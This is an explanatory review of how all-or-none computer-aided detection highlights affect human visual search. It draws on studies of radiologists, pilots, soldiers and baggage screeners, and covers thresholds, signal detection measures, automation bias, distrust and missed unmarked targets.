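# How all-or-none computer highlights can harm human visual search

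## Highlights drawn by a detector, and how they can help or mislead

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places in an image for a human reader to examine. It is best known for its use in medicine. For example, a radiologist might open a chest X-ray on which the software has drawn one box, around a pale spot near the top of the left lung. The box draws attention to a spot that a tired radiologist might have missed, but the spot may be only two ribs crossing. The software may also fail to mark a tumour lower down, and the radiologist may search that part of the lung less carefully than if the image had no marks.

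This kind of box is a *hard highlight*, an all-or-none mark (box, circle or arrow) that the software shows wherever a detector's score passes a threshold. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) contrast it with the *soft highlight*, a graded cue whose strength varies with the detector's confidence at each place in the image. Medical software had by then used similar boxes and arrows for twenty years.

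Kneusel and Mozer are concerned with radiologists, analysts of satellite photographs and airport baggage screeners. All three groups search crowded images for a few important things, need years to become good at it, and still miss targets when their attention lapses. Most of the evidence on the harm highlights do comes from radiologists, especially those who read chest X-rays and mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Some of the rest comes from soldiers and pilots working with alarms, and from volunteers searching for letters on a computer screen.

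### From score to box

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical CAD products before they go on sale, and its *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) lists the parts that makers should describe. The software first processes the image, for instance by filtering out noise or tracing the outline of an organ. It then measures features of regions within the image, such as their shape. A classifier uses those measurements to rate each region. The classifier can be as simple as a cut-off on one feature or as complex as a neural network. Finally, the software marks the regions whose ratings pass a threshold.

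Transpara, a commercial AI program for mammograms, starts in much the same way. According to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (2026), it searches the four standard views of the breasts for soft-tissue lesions and microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium). It combines its findings into suspicious regions and scores each one from 1 to 100.

The table illustrates the threshold's effect with invented scores for five regions of one chest X-ray. Two of the regions contain nodules, small round growths that may be cancer.

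| Region | What is there | Score | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nodule | 0.92 | Box | Box | Box |
| B | Two ribs crossing | 0.51 | Blank | Box | Box |
| C | Nodule | 0.49 | Blank | Blank | Box |
| D | Blood vessel seen end-on | 0.44 | Blank | Blank | Box |
| E | Clear lung | 0.03 | Blank | Blank | Blank |

With the threshold at 0.50, the radiologist sees boxes on A and B. The box on A is correct. The box on B is a *false mark*, a highlight on something that is not a target. C is an *unmarked target*, a real target that the detector failed to highlight. The scores of B and C differ by only 0.02, but only B gets a box. Without a box, C looks the same as E, even though C's score is sixteen times as high. The boxes on A and B are identical, so the radiologist cannot tell that the detector was nearly certain about A but gave B roughly even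 odds.

Lowering the threshold to 0.40 marks the nodule at C but adds a second false mark, on the blood vessel. Raising it to 0.60 removes every false mark but leaves C unmarked. No threshold marks only the two nodules, because the detector scored the crossing ribs higher than one of them, so marking only the nodules would require a better detector.

Developers of real systems face the same choice. In *Tri-Reader*, Tushar and Lo (2026) built a program that proposes lung nodules on CT scans for human annotators to check. They set a minimum score of 0.20 for its last stage after weighing, on validation scans, the nodules kept against the length of the list annotators would have to check.

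Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more cancers unflagged, as Han, Yun and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*. They ran a commercial AI program, which scores lesions from 0 to 100, on 194 mammograms with suspicious lesions, 88 of them malignant. At a threshold of 35, the program flagged 80% of the cancers and correctly left 78% of the harmless lesions unflagged. At 63, it flagged 72% of the cancers and left 95% of the harmless lesions unflagged. The higher threshold would therefore spare about 18 women a false alarm but miss about seven more cancers. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, which the scores don't measure.

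A product may have several cut-offs at once. Han and colleagues used Lunit INSIGHT, and *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings with Artificial-Intelligence-Based, Computer-Aided Diagnosis* describes how an earlier version displayed its results. For scores above 10%, it printed the number and outlined the area with a line that grew thicker as the probability of cancer rose, so the display was already partly graded. For scores below 10%, it showed only the word "low". Transpara has also limited the number of marks. In the data behind *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases Proceeding to Stereotactic Biopsy* (2025), version 1.7.1 marked at most the two most suspicious lesions in each breast, so a third would go unmarked however high it scored. It also gave no exact number for any lesion scoring 42 or less.

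A blank area can also mean that the detector was not designed to find what is there. The FDA gives the example of a lung device that does not identify calcified nodules, and wants makers to teach users about such limits. For devices that let clinicians adjust the threshold, the FDA recommends that makers report performance at each available setting and train clinicians to choose one that suits their practice.

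### Sensitivity, specificity and d-prime

*Sensitivity* is the share of real targets, or of cases containing one, that a detector or a person finds. *Specificity* is the share of target-free cases that the detector or person correctly calls clear. In Han and colleagues' figures, the threshold of 35 has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.78.

Specificity works poorly for software that can put several marks on one image, since a single false mark makes the whole case count as a false positive. The FDA therefore recommends plotting sensitivity against the average number of false marks per case, which is called a free-response (FROC) curve. For example, on a test set of 198 scans, Tushar and Lo's program found 68% of the nodules at a setting that allowed an average of one false mark per scan.

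Either number alone can flatter. A reader who calls every X-ray abnormal has perfect sensitivity and is no use to anyone. Signal detection theory, a framework from statistics and psychology, deals with this by separating two things: how well the observer tells targets from non-targets, and how willing the observer is to say "yes". Its measure of the first is *d-prime*, written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

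The hit rate equals sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate equals one minus specificity. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

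A radiologist who reports a nodule on 84% of the X-rays that contain one and on 16% of those that do not has a d′ of 1 − (−1), or 2. A colleague reports nodules on 98% of the X-rays that contain one, but also on 50% of the clear ones. Since z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.50) is 0, the colleague's d′ is also about 2. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) uses the same pairs of rates for two people trying to recognise faces. If half of the cases contain a target, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, yet they are equally good at telling targets from non-targets. The second needs less evidence before saying "yes". A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell targets from non-targets at all.

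Real data often break the assumptions behind d′. According to Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), the evidence for targets and for non-targets must each follow a bell curve, and the two curves must have the same spread. Otherwise d′ changes when only the threshold has moved. Han and colleagues' figures show this effect. For the same software and the same mammograms, the formula gives a d′ of about 1.6 at a threshold of 35 and about 2.2 at a threshold of 63. The scores of malignant lesions in that set varied much more than those of benign ones. For this reason, researchers often prefer the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Han and colleagues' whole set it was 0.87.

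A box can make a reader more willing to say "yes" without making the reader better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. Someone who starts reporting whatever the software has boxed, and little else, may find more of the marked tumours but also raise more false alarms and miss more of the unmarked ones. The total number of tumours found might well rise, so judging whether the aid has helped requires a measure that includes both misses and false alarms, in both the marked and unmarked parts of the picture.

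### Too much trust and too little

*Over-reliance* means trusting the aid more than its accuracy warrants, for example by searching unmarked areas less. *Distrust* means ignoring or discounting an aid that would have helped. Kneusel and Mozer link both to how good the software appears to be. When it seems reliable, people rely on it and miss targets it hasn't highlighted. When it seems unreliable, they have to spend effort ignoring its highlights. Researchers who study automation more broadly call these two failures misuse and disuse, terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*.

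The danger of relying on a detector depends on how many tumours it misses. A radiologist who skims the unmarked parts of each picture will miss few tumours if the detector marks 99 in every 100, but a great many if it marks 75. Skimming can be a sensible way to save time with the first detector and dangerous with the second. Radiologists seldom have a good way of knowing which kind they are using, because when they and the detector both miss a tumour, nothing reveals the error that day.

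Readers can see false marks, by contrast, and where targets are rare, most marks are false. Between three and five women in every thousand who attend breast screening have cancer. Suppose a detector flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy cases. In 10,000 mammograms, 50 of which show a cancer, it flags 45 of the cancers and 995 healthy women, or about 22 false flags for every true one. A radiologist who learns from experience to dismiss the flags is responding to the actual odds, but will still sometimes dismiss a cancer. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attribute many of them to designers who set the trade-off between misses and false alarms without considering how rare the condition is.

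Changing the detector's threshold does not solve the problem. A low threshold leaves few targets unmarked but produces many false marks, which can make readers distrust the highlights. Raising it makes each mark more believable but leaves more targets in unmarked areas, where an over-reliant reader looks least. A more accurate detector reduces both kinds of error, but it also gives readers more reason to relax.

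A reader's response depends on more than the detector's accuracy. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA tells makers to consider whether the marks appear with the image or only after a first unaided reading, what they look like, how many there are, and whether users know which abnormalities the device can mark. Two products with identical detectors could therefore affect their users differently.

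### Failing to look, and looking without reporting

Radiology researchers have sorted missed targets into three types since 1978, when Kundel and colleagues recorded the eye movements of people searching chest X-rays for nodules. In a *search error*, the eyes never land on the target. In a *recognition error*, they land on it but quickly leave. In a *decision error*, they rest on it for some time, but the reader still does not report it. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find when reading mammograms?*, follow Kundel's group in separating recognition errors from decision errors at 480 milliseconds of looking. In the 1978 recordings, 30% of misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the reader had looked directly at the nodule in most of the misses.

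The boundaries are rough. An eye tracker records where the gaze points but not how much of the surrounding image the reader takes in, so researchers must choose a radius. Wolfe and colleagues counted a lesion as looked at if the gaze fell inside its outline or within 1.5 degrees of its centre, about 1.3 centimetres on their screen. The time limit is also a convention. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021) points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off may put some misses in the wrong class.

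A box works well against search errors because it draws the reader's eyes to a place they might have missed. It is less effective against decision errors, in which the reader has already looked at the spot and judged it harmless. Whether a box makes the reader reconsider depends on how much the reader trusts boxes. Distrust also causes decision errors, when the reader looks at a correctly marked tumour and dismisses it as another false mark.

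Over-reliance can lead to either kind of miss. The reader may never look at the unmarked tumour because the boxes have drawn their eyes elsewhere, or may look at it for a full second, feel unsure, and judge it normal because it has no box. The radiologist's written report looks the same in both cases, so it takes an eye tracker to tell them apart. Making readers search the whole picture before any boxes appear should help those who would not otherwise have looked at the tumour. It may do little for those who see it but take the lack of a box as a reason to dismiss it.

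## Soldiers, pilots and baggage searchers with imperfect cues and alarms

Many of the terms for how people use computer marks come from research on pilots, soldiers and machine operators. Most of the early work concerned alarms, which signal that something is wrong but often don't show where. Later experiments with headsets and baggage X-rays used cues that point to a place, as a hard highlight does.

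Both misuse and disuse have done damage outside the laboratory. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system failed, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley add a third failure, *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a job without considering how the people who remain will perform. An example might be a hospital that buys a detector with a very low threshold and leaves its radiologists to dismiss hundreds of false marks. Radiologists who stop looking at the marks are guilty of disuse, but the hospital's decision led them to it.

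Parasuraman and Riley found it hard to predict who will use an aid, because trust, workload and risk all influence the decision and affect one another, and people differ a great deal. How well people monitor an aid depends on their workload, how reliable and consistent the aid is, and how easily they can see what it is doing.

### When the aid stays silent

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It can lead to an *omission error*, which is missing something because the machine did not point it out, such as a tumour without a box around it. It can also lead to a *commission error*, which is acting on a machine's wrong indication, such as ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue because it has a box around it.

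*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the numbers. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. A gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked too late missed the event.

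Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), while the students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Neither group got a prompt for these events, so the difference must come from having an aid that usually gave one. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

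The aid still increased the average number of correct responses. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's published summary, that students without the aid outperformed those with it, is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Compared with the unaided students, the aided students handled about 11 more events correctly when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. If they had kept trusting it as much, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five.

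That break-even point is probably a little low. Students without the aid couldn't follow its wrong instructions, and seem to have received full marks on those six events. Skitka also counted any response to an unprompted event, even the wrong button, as noticing it. Both rules make the unaided group look better on the 12 events than on the other 88, where it got 82% right. The omission result doesn't have this problem, because Skitka scored both groups the same way on the six unprompted events.

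The students underestimated the aid but still failed to check it. By Skitka's count, it prompted them correctly on about 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. The attention they saved had no visible benefit elsewhere, since the aided group did no better than the unaided group at the joystick task and found the work just as hard.

### Knowing the aid can fail, and still not looking

Skitka's results and Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), both suggest that people over-rely on machines for reasons other than just thinking too highly of them, and that accurate information about error rates would not solve most of the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey brought together two lines of research that had developed separately, one on *complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system too little, and one on automation bias in decisions.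 They argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and the automated task competes with manual ones. Operators look at whatever seems to need attention, which the automated system seldom does. The longer it runs without incident, the more reasonable it is to look at it less. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They also found automation bias in experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

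Skitka suggests that people make commission errors either because they act on the machine's advice before checking anything else, or because they check the gauges but give them less weight than the advice. Search errors and decision errors in radiology differ in much the same way. Larger gauges might help operators who do not look at them, but would do little for those who look and then follow the advice anyway.

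### Distrust after visible errors

Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma showed the opposite failure. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), they looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether it had detected a soldier. This task is much closer to reading an X-ray than the flight task was, since it involves a still picture, a hidden target and a second opinion from a machine.

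The students at first thought the aid was trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) describe a belief that could produce this pattern, the "perfect automation schema". People who hold it expect machines to be nearly flawless and forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. Easy mistakes seem to be especially damaging to trust. In baggage screening, people lose trust in a detector that makes errors they would not have made themselves, even when it is more accurate than they are overall.

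Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why the aid might err could prevent the loss of trust. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted. The explanation made errors seem understandable, but it didn't help the students judge how often to expect them.

Telling people the error rate may work better. In a simulated task of telling friendly soldiers from enemies, 24 people used an aid whose reliability varied, and the experimenters told half of them how reliable it was. That half adjusted their decisions to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the others. For a radiologist, the equivalent would be knowing how many cancers the software leaves unmarked, as well as that it sometimes confuses crossing ribs with nodules. Skitka's results suggest that the figure would not be enough on its own, since the students in that study already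 had a low opinion of their aid.

### Compliance and reliance

In work published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer divided trust in an alarm into two parts. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm signals, and *reliance* is relaxing when it is silent. Someone who gets out of bed when the smoke alarm sounds is complying with it, and someone who sleeps soundly because it has not sounded is relying on it. Experimenters can measure compliance by how often and how quickly people respond to alarms, and reliance by how much attention people give to other work while the alarm is quiet.

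The distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms should reduce compliance, because they make each signal less believable. They should not affect reliance, because they give no reason to doubt the detector when it is silent. Misses should reduce reliance but not compliance. If this were right, a designer who moved a detector's threshold would know whether compliance or reliance would suffer.

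The first half of the prediction is the *cry wolf* effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often to true alarms after many false ones. In 2006, Dixon and Wickens reported results that fitted the whole prediction fairly well. False alarms mainly affected compliance, misses mainly affected reliance, and the two effects seemed largely independent.

A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found a different result in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while using an automated aid to monitor a system for failures. For some, the aid tended to give false alarms, and for others it tended to miss failures. Misses reduced only reliance, as predicted, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. False alarms also harmed performance on the monitoring task more than misses did, and harmed tracking at least as much.

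The effect of false alarms on reliance is hard to justify rationally. If an aid's only errors are false alarms, it never misses a failure, so a person can safely ignore the system it monitors whenever it gives no alarm. People who keep checking anyway seem to have lost trust in the aid as a whole. One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. The operator looks, finds nothing wrong and remembers the wasted effort, whereas a missed failure may go unnoticed. Warden and colleagues also conclude from earlier research that people notice a drop in reliability more when it comes from false alarms.

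The result may not fully generalise to real detectors. If an aid makes only one kind of error, either its signals or its silences are always right. Real detectors make both kinds of error, and people may treat them differently from such an aid.

Designers sometimes have reason to prefer false alarms to misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a task resembling flight control while watching for other aircraft on a display with an imperfect alert. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less, but their flying improved. Wickens and Colcombe judged a ratio of four false alarms to each miss worthwhile. An alert with a lower threshold misses fewer aircraft, which gives pilots better grounds for leaving the traffic display alone. In that experiment, this benefit seems to have outweighed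 any general loss of trust.

Meyer's terms are therefore useful for describing behavior, but we can't rely on the prediction that each kind of error harms only one response. Too many false marks make a radiologist distrust the marks, and may also stop the radiologist from saving any time on the unmarked areas. That could protect patients, because a radiologist who no longer believes the software has to search the whole image.

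### Cues that point to a place

An alarm leaves its user to find the problem, but an arrow or a box removes much of that work. Warden and colleagues give a simple formula for how long a person takes to find one target among similar objects by inspecting them one at a time:

search time = *a* + *nT*/2

Here *n* is the number of non-target objects, *T* is the time to inspect and reject one of them, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because, on average, a person finds the target after inspecting half of the objects. A perfect cue cuts the total to *a* + *T* because the person has to inspect only one object. With 48 objects and a *T* of about 0.4 seconds, the cue saves nearly ten seconds.

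The cue saves time by letting the person skip the other objects. This is harmless if the room contains one target and the cue is right. If another target is among the skipped objects, the cue causes the person to miss it.

Yeh and Wickens studied this risk with soldiers in a series of experiments around 2000. The soldiers searched a simulated landscape for military targets, and a display cued some of these. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999), written with Seagull, the scene sometimes also contained a nuclear device, which was more important than any other target but had no cue. Cues helped the soldiers find expected targets but made them more likely to miss the nuclear device. The researchers call this *attentional tunnelling*, meaning that attention stays on what the display indicates at the expense of everything else in view.

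The kind of display also mattered. According to Warden and colleagues, Yeh and Wickens compared cues on a hand-held screen with an arrow that a head-mounted display laid over the scene. The cues were right 85% of the time. The headset arrow helped more when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target. People using the headset were also worse at detecting important threats that had no cue.

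Pilots show a similar pattern with head-up displays, which project flight information onto the view ahead. Warden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which displays that aligned symbols with the real scene helped pilots overall, but made them worse at detecting outside events that the displays did not show.

Warden and colleagues' own experiment tested whether the harm persists with a modern headset, the Microsoft HoloLens 2. They analysed data from 56 students, who sat in a room with 48 objects built from coloured blocks. On each trial a student studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then searched for it. The headset displayed an arrow pointing towards the object, a small map with its position marked, a picture of it, or no cue. The cues were always right for half of the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the other half. On those trials the target was missing from the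 room, and the arrow or map indicated a lookalike that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. Students were supposed to report that the target was absent.

Students in the second group chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. The map produced almost the same pattern. With the picture, accuracy fell much less, from 80% to 43%. Students using the picture still had to search, and they could compare each candidate with the image in front of them. Those using the arrow or map had to rely on memory when a wrong cue made checking most important.

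Students were told that the cues "may NOT BE PERFECTLY RELIABLE", and some did check them. Students took an average of 41 seconds when they overrode a wrong arrow and 11 seconds when they followed it. The shorter time was close to that of students with perfect cues, so most of those who chose the lookalike had probably followed the arrow without checking. But not every mistake was automation bias. Unaided students were right only about 65% of the time, so some students with wrong cues would have chosen a wrong object anyway. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, so the 13% is based on about 56 trials.

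Even the imperfect cues raised accuracy above the unaided level, because the gain on the many trials with a correct cue outweighed the loss on the few with a wrong one, as in Skitka's flights. An experimenter who looked only at average accuracy would recommend the arrow, but students followed that cue most blindly when it was wrong.

The 2023 experiment shows that people still follow false cues. It didn't test whether they miss uncued targets, because no trial contained a second target. Later headset experiments found the same bias towards wrong cues, but only a trend towards missing an unexpected, high-priority, uncued target. The evidence that present-day headsets make people miss uncued targets (tunnelling) is therefore weaker than the evidence that they lead people to follow false cues (commission errors).

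### Direct and indirect cues in baggage X-rays

Airport baggage screening is the closest of these tasks to radiology because screeners search still X-ray images. A detector can help them with a *direct cue*, which marks the suspected object in the image, as a hard highlight does. It can instead give an *indirect cue*, which signals only that the bag contains something suspicious, so the screener still has to find it.

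Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan compared the two in *Effects of Automation Failure in a Luggage Screening Task* (2005). Goh's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (2005), made the same comparison using two aids of different reliability. It also covered how well people learn the visual skill itself. Learning is a separate concern from errors on any one bag, since a screener who always follows a box may get little practice at recognising a knife unaided.

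Warden and colleagues accept that a more reliable aid usually leads to more errors on the rare occasions when it fails, but they cite Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan as an exception. How an aid's reliability relates to the harm its failures do may therefore depend on the task and the type of cue.

*Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018) returned to the comparison with 140 participants, who searched X-rays of cabin bags for prohibited items. They worked alone, with direct cues, with indirect cues, or with their choice of cue. Direct cues gave the best detection and the fastest responses, while having a choice brought no benefit. A more reliable system improved performance and increased trust, and Chavaillaz and colleagues recommended direct cues from a highly reliable system.

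In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) tested a less accurate aid, and their results support the second half of that recommendation. Participants had either five or ten seconds to search each X-rayed bag. They uncovered parts of the image with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they inspected before deciding. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether a threat was present. Overall, the aid made performance worse, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its moderate reliability.

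An aid with almost the same reliability had helped the students in Warden and colleagues' experiment. The difference may depend partly on how accurate people were without the aid. Someone who is right 65% of the time alone can gain a lot even by blindly following a cue that is right 83% of the time. Someone already about as accurate as the aid has less to gain, and can benefit only by working out when to overrule it. Expert radiologists are usually closer to the second case, so a good detector may help them less than it helps students.

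### From alarms to marks on still images

The findings on false cues should transfer most easily. A box on two crossing ribs is like an arrow pointing at a lookalike, because in both cases the person has to decide whether to trust the machine or what they see. The students in Warden and colleagues' and Dzindolet and colleagues' studies had only one task, so neither commission errors nor distrust requires the distractions of a cockpit. AI marks on mammograms have since produced automation bias in experienced radiologists too.

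Complacency is less certain to transfer to radiology, because it depends on competing tasks. Skitka's students had to control a joystick while watching the gauges. A radiologist may be tired or short of time, but normally examines one patient's images at a time. The images also stay on the screen, so a radiologist can return to a doubtful shadow as time allows, whereas a gauge reading disappeared after ten seconds.

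Unmarked images also differ from quiet alarms. The user of a quiet alarm can do other work, but a radiologist still has to read an X-ray without any marks, so reliance takes the form of a quicker or less thorough search. One image can also call for compliance and reliance at once. If the computer draws a box on the left lung and leaves the right lung blank, the radiologist may respond to both the box and the lack of one within the same few seconds. Alarm experiments measure responses to signals and silences at different moments, so they do not show how one affects the other.

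Tunnelling might be weaker on a screen than in a headset. The soldiers and students had to turn their heads to search a wide scene, and the cue influenced which part of it they faced. A radiologist can usually see the whole lung or breast around the box. But the eye-movement studies of chest X-rays give no reason to assume the radiologist will notice a nodule in plain view.

Medical images are also more ambiguous than gauges. Skitka's students had a gauge they knew was accurate, so following the aid when it contradicted the gauge was plainly a mistake. A radiologist has only the image, which may look as much like a fold of normal tissue as a tumour. It is then sensible to give the software some weight, and a wrong decision after doing so does not by itself prove automation bias. To show that bias, an experimenter has to compare how the same or similar readers judge the same images with and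 without the marks.

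## Radiologists reading X-rays with marks that are sometimes wrong

Researchers in the United States and Britain began comparing radiologists' readings with and without marks in the early 1990s, first with circles on chest X-rays and later with the output of real detectors on mammograms. They generally found that accurate marks helped and that readers did worse on whatever the marks left out. Estimates of that drop range from about 4 to 25 percentage points, and much of the difference comes from how the studies made the comparison.

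### Circles that reveal nothing

A box on an X-ray draws the reader's eye to a place and also shows that a detector found something there. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, separated these two effects by putting a circle on X-rays with and without tumours. The circle showed readers where to look but not whether a tumour was there, so trust in a detector could not affect their judgments.

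The experiments used 40 chest X-rays, half of which contained one faint simulated tumour. When a circle appeared, it was about six centimetres wide on the screen and enclosed the tumour or, on the clear X-rays, a matching patch of lung. Just before each X-ray, two short lines on a grey screen showed the region the reader would have to judge. The lines appeared whether or not a circle followed, so the only difference was the circle. The readers were radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). In most of the experiments they saw each X-ray for a fifth of a second, too briefly to move their eyes.

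In the first experiment, five residents searched freely for 15 seconds and did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50. The lines raised the AUC to 0.61, and the lines and circle together raised it to 0.77. In a second experiment, four other residents gained about as much from the circle when they had two seconds to look.

Two further experiments suggest that the circle helped residents ignore the rest of the lung. When they had more time and an eye tracker was running, 15% of their fixations landed directly on the tumour with a circle and 8% without one. The researchers also greyed out three-quarters of the pixels outside the region. Without a circle, this cut the residents' false alarms from 43% to 29% and brought their performance close to the level they reached with one. It made no difference when the circle was present.

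That would be a disadvantage if the rest of the lung contained a tumour. In the last experiment, the researchers placed a second tumour within about three centimetres of the circle's edge on half of the X-rays. They told four new residents that tumours were equally likely inside and outside the region, and asked them to judge each area separately.

| | Lines only | Lines and circle |
|---|---|---|
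| Tumours inside the region found | 59% | 81% |
| False alarms inside | 44% | 36% |
| Tumours outside the region found | 35% | 18% |
| False alarms outside | 16% | 15% |

The circle raised the residents' calculated d′, a measure of how well they told tumours from healthy lung, from about 0.4 to 1.2 inside the region and lowered it from about 0.6 to 0.1 outside. The total number of tumours they found hardly changed, from about 75 of 160 without the circle to 79 with it.

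Finding one tumour did not cause the residents to miss the other, since they reported outside tumours equally often whether or not they had reported one inside. But the evidence for the loss is weaker than the table suggests. The statistical test treated 80 decisions by four people as independent. When Krupinski and colleagues compared the four residents' AUCs instead, the fall outside the circle, from 0.62 to 0.56, was not significant. The residents also always judged the area inside the circle first and could not look again, so the experiment does not show how often a radiologist with a minute to search would fail to move on to the rest of the lung.

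### Better and worse detectors

Real detectors vary in how many targets they leave unmarked and how many false marks they make. Bin Zheng, David Gur and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh varied both in a 2001 experiment, which Gur (2005) reprints in *Remote Patient Management in a Mammographic Screening Environment in Underserved Areas*. Seven radiologists read 120 mammography cases five times, with at least ten days between readings of the same case. The cases contained 95 lesions (57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications), some malignant and some benign. The researchers chose lesions that were hard to see.

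One of the five readings had no marks. For the other four, the researchers marked a random 90% or 50% of the lesions and added an average of 0.5 or 2 false marks per image, taken from their own detector's mistakes.

The most accurate marks (90% of lesions, 0.5 false marks) improved detection compared with no marks. Performance fell as the marks got worse, and Gur's group concluded that radiologists could do worse with a poor detector than with none. Extra false marks did more harm to the search for masses, while the search for microcalcification clusters depended more on how many of them the detector marked. Radiologists found about 60% of the clusters without marks or with the less sensitive detector, and about 75% with the more sensitive one. The marks had no measurable effect on how well radiologists told malignant lesions from benign ones after finding them.

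The group counted each kind of miss to see whether marks also made radiologists miss what was unmarked. The figures are averages per radiologist.

| Lesions marked, false marks per image | Unmarked lesions | Unmarked lesions missed | Unmarked lesions missed but found in the reading without marks | Marked lesions missed but found in the reading without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 0.5 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
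| 90%, 2 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 50%, 0.5 | 47 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 50%, 2 | 47 | 18.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 |

The paper emphasises the rise in missed unmarked lesions from 5.7 to 14.4 and 18.0, but most of that rise occurred because there were 47 unmarked lesions to miss instead of ten. The fourth column is more informative because it counts only lesions that the same radiologist had found without marks. The marks did not cause all of these misses either. Radiologists often disagree with themselves when they reread a case, and the last column shows that they also lost four or five correctly marked lesions.

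The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the number of false marks. With four times as many false marks, radiologists missed 5.7 unmarked lesions that they had found without marks, up from 3.0, a statistically significant increase. The total number of unmarked lesions they missed also rose, from 14.4 to 18.0, but not significantly. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that false marks in one place make radiologists miss lesions in another, but little evidence about the effect of leaving a lesion unmarked.

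*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) describes another reading of the same 120 cases, in which one radiologist ignored every marked region and searched only the rest. That radiologist found between 43% and 60% of the unmarked lesions, depending on the marks, but 76% of all lesions when there were no marks. The radiologist again found fewer unmarked lesions when there were more false marks. Because the radiologist was ignoring the marks, distraction is a likelier cause than reliance on them, as with the circles. But this was one person, and the 76% includes easier lesions. The ten lesions that the better detector left unmarked were unusually hard, since the other seven radiologists missed more than half of them.

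The Pittsburgh radiologists saw the marks as soon as a case appeared, although they could then remove them. An obvious precaution is to have radiologists read the images unaided first. *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, 2004) later compared marks shown at once with marks shown after a first reading. Later experiments, such as those in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, examined the use of marks when cancers are rare. A large British trial had meanwhile told its readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, which were on a separate sheet of paper.

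### Cancers with no mark, or with a mark in the wrong place

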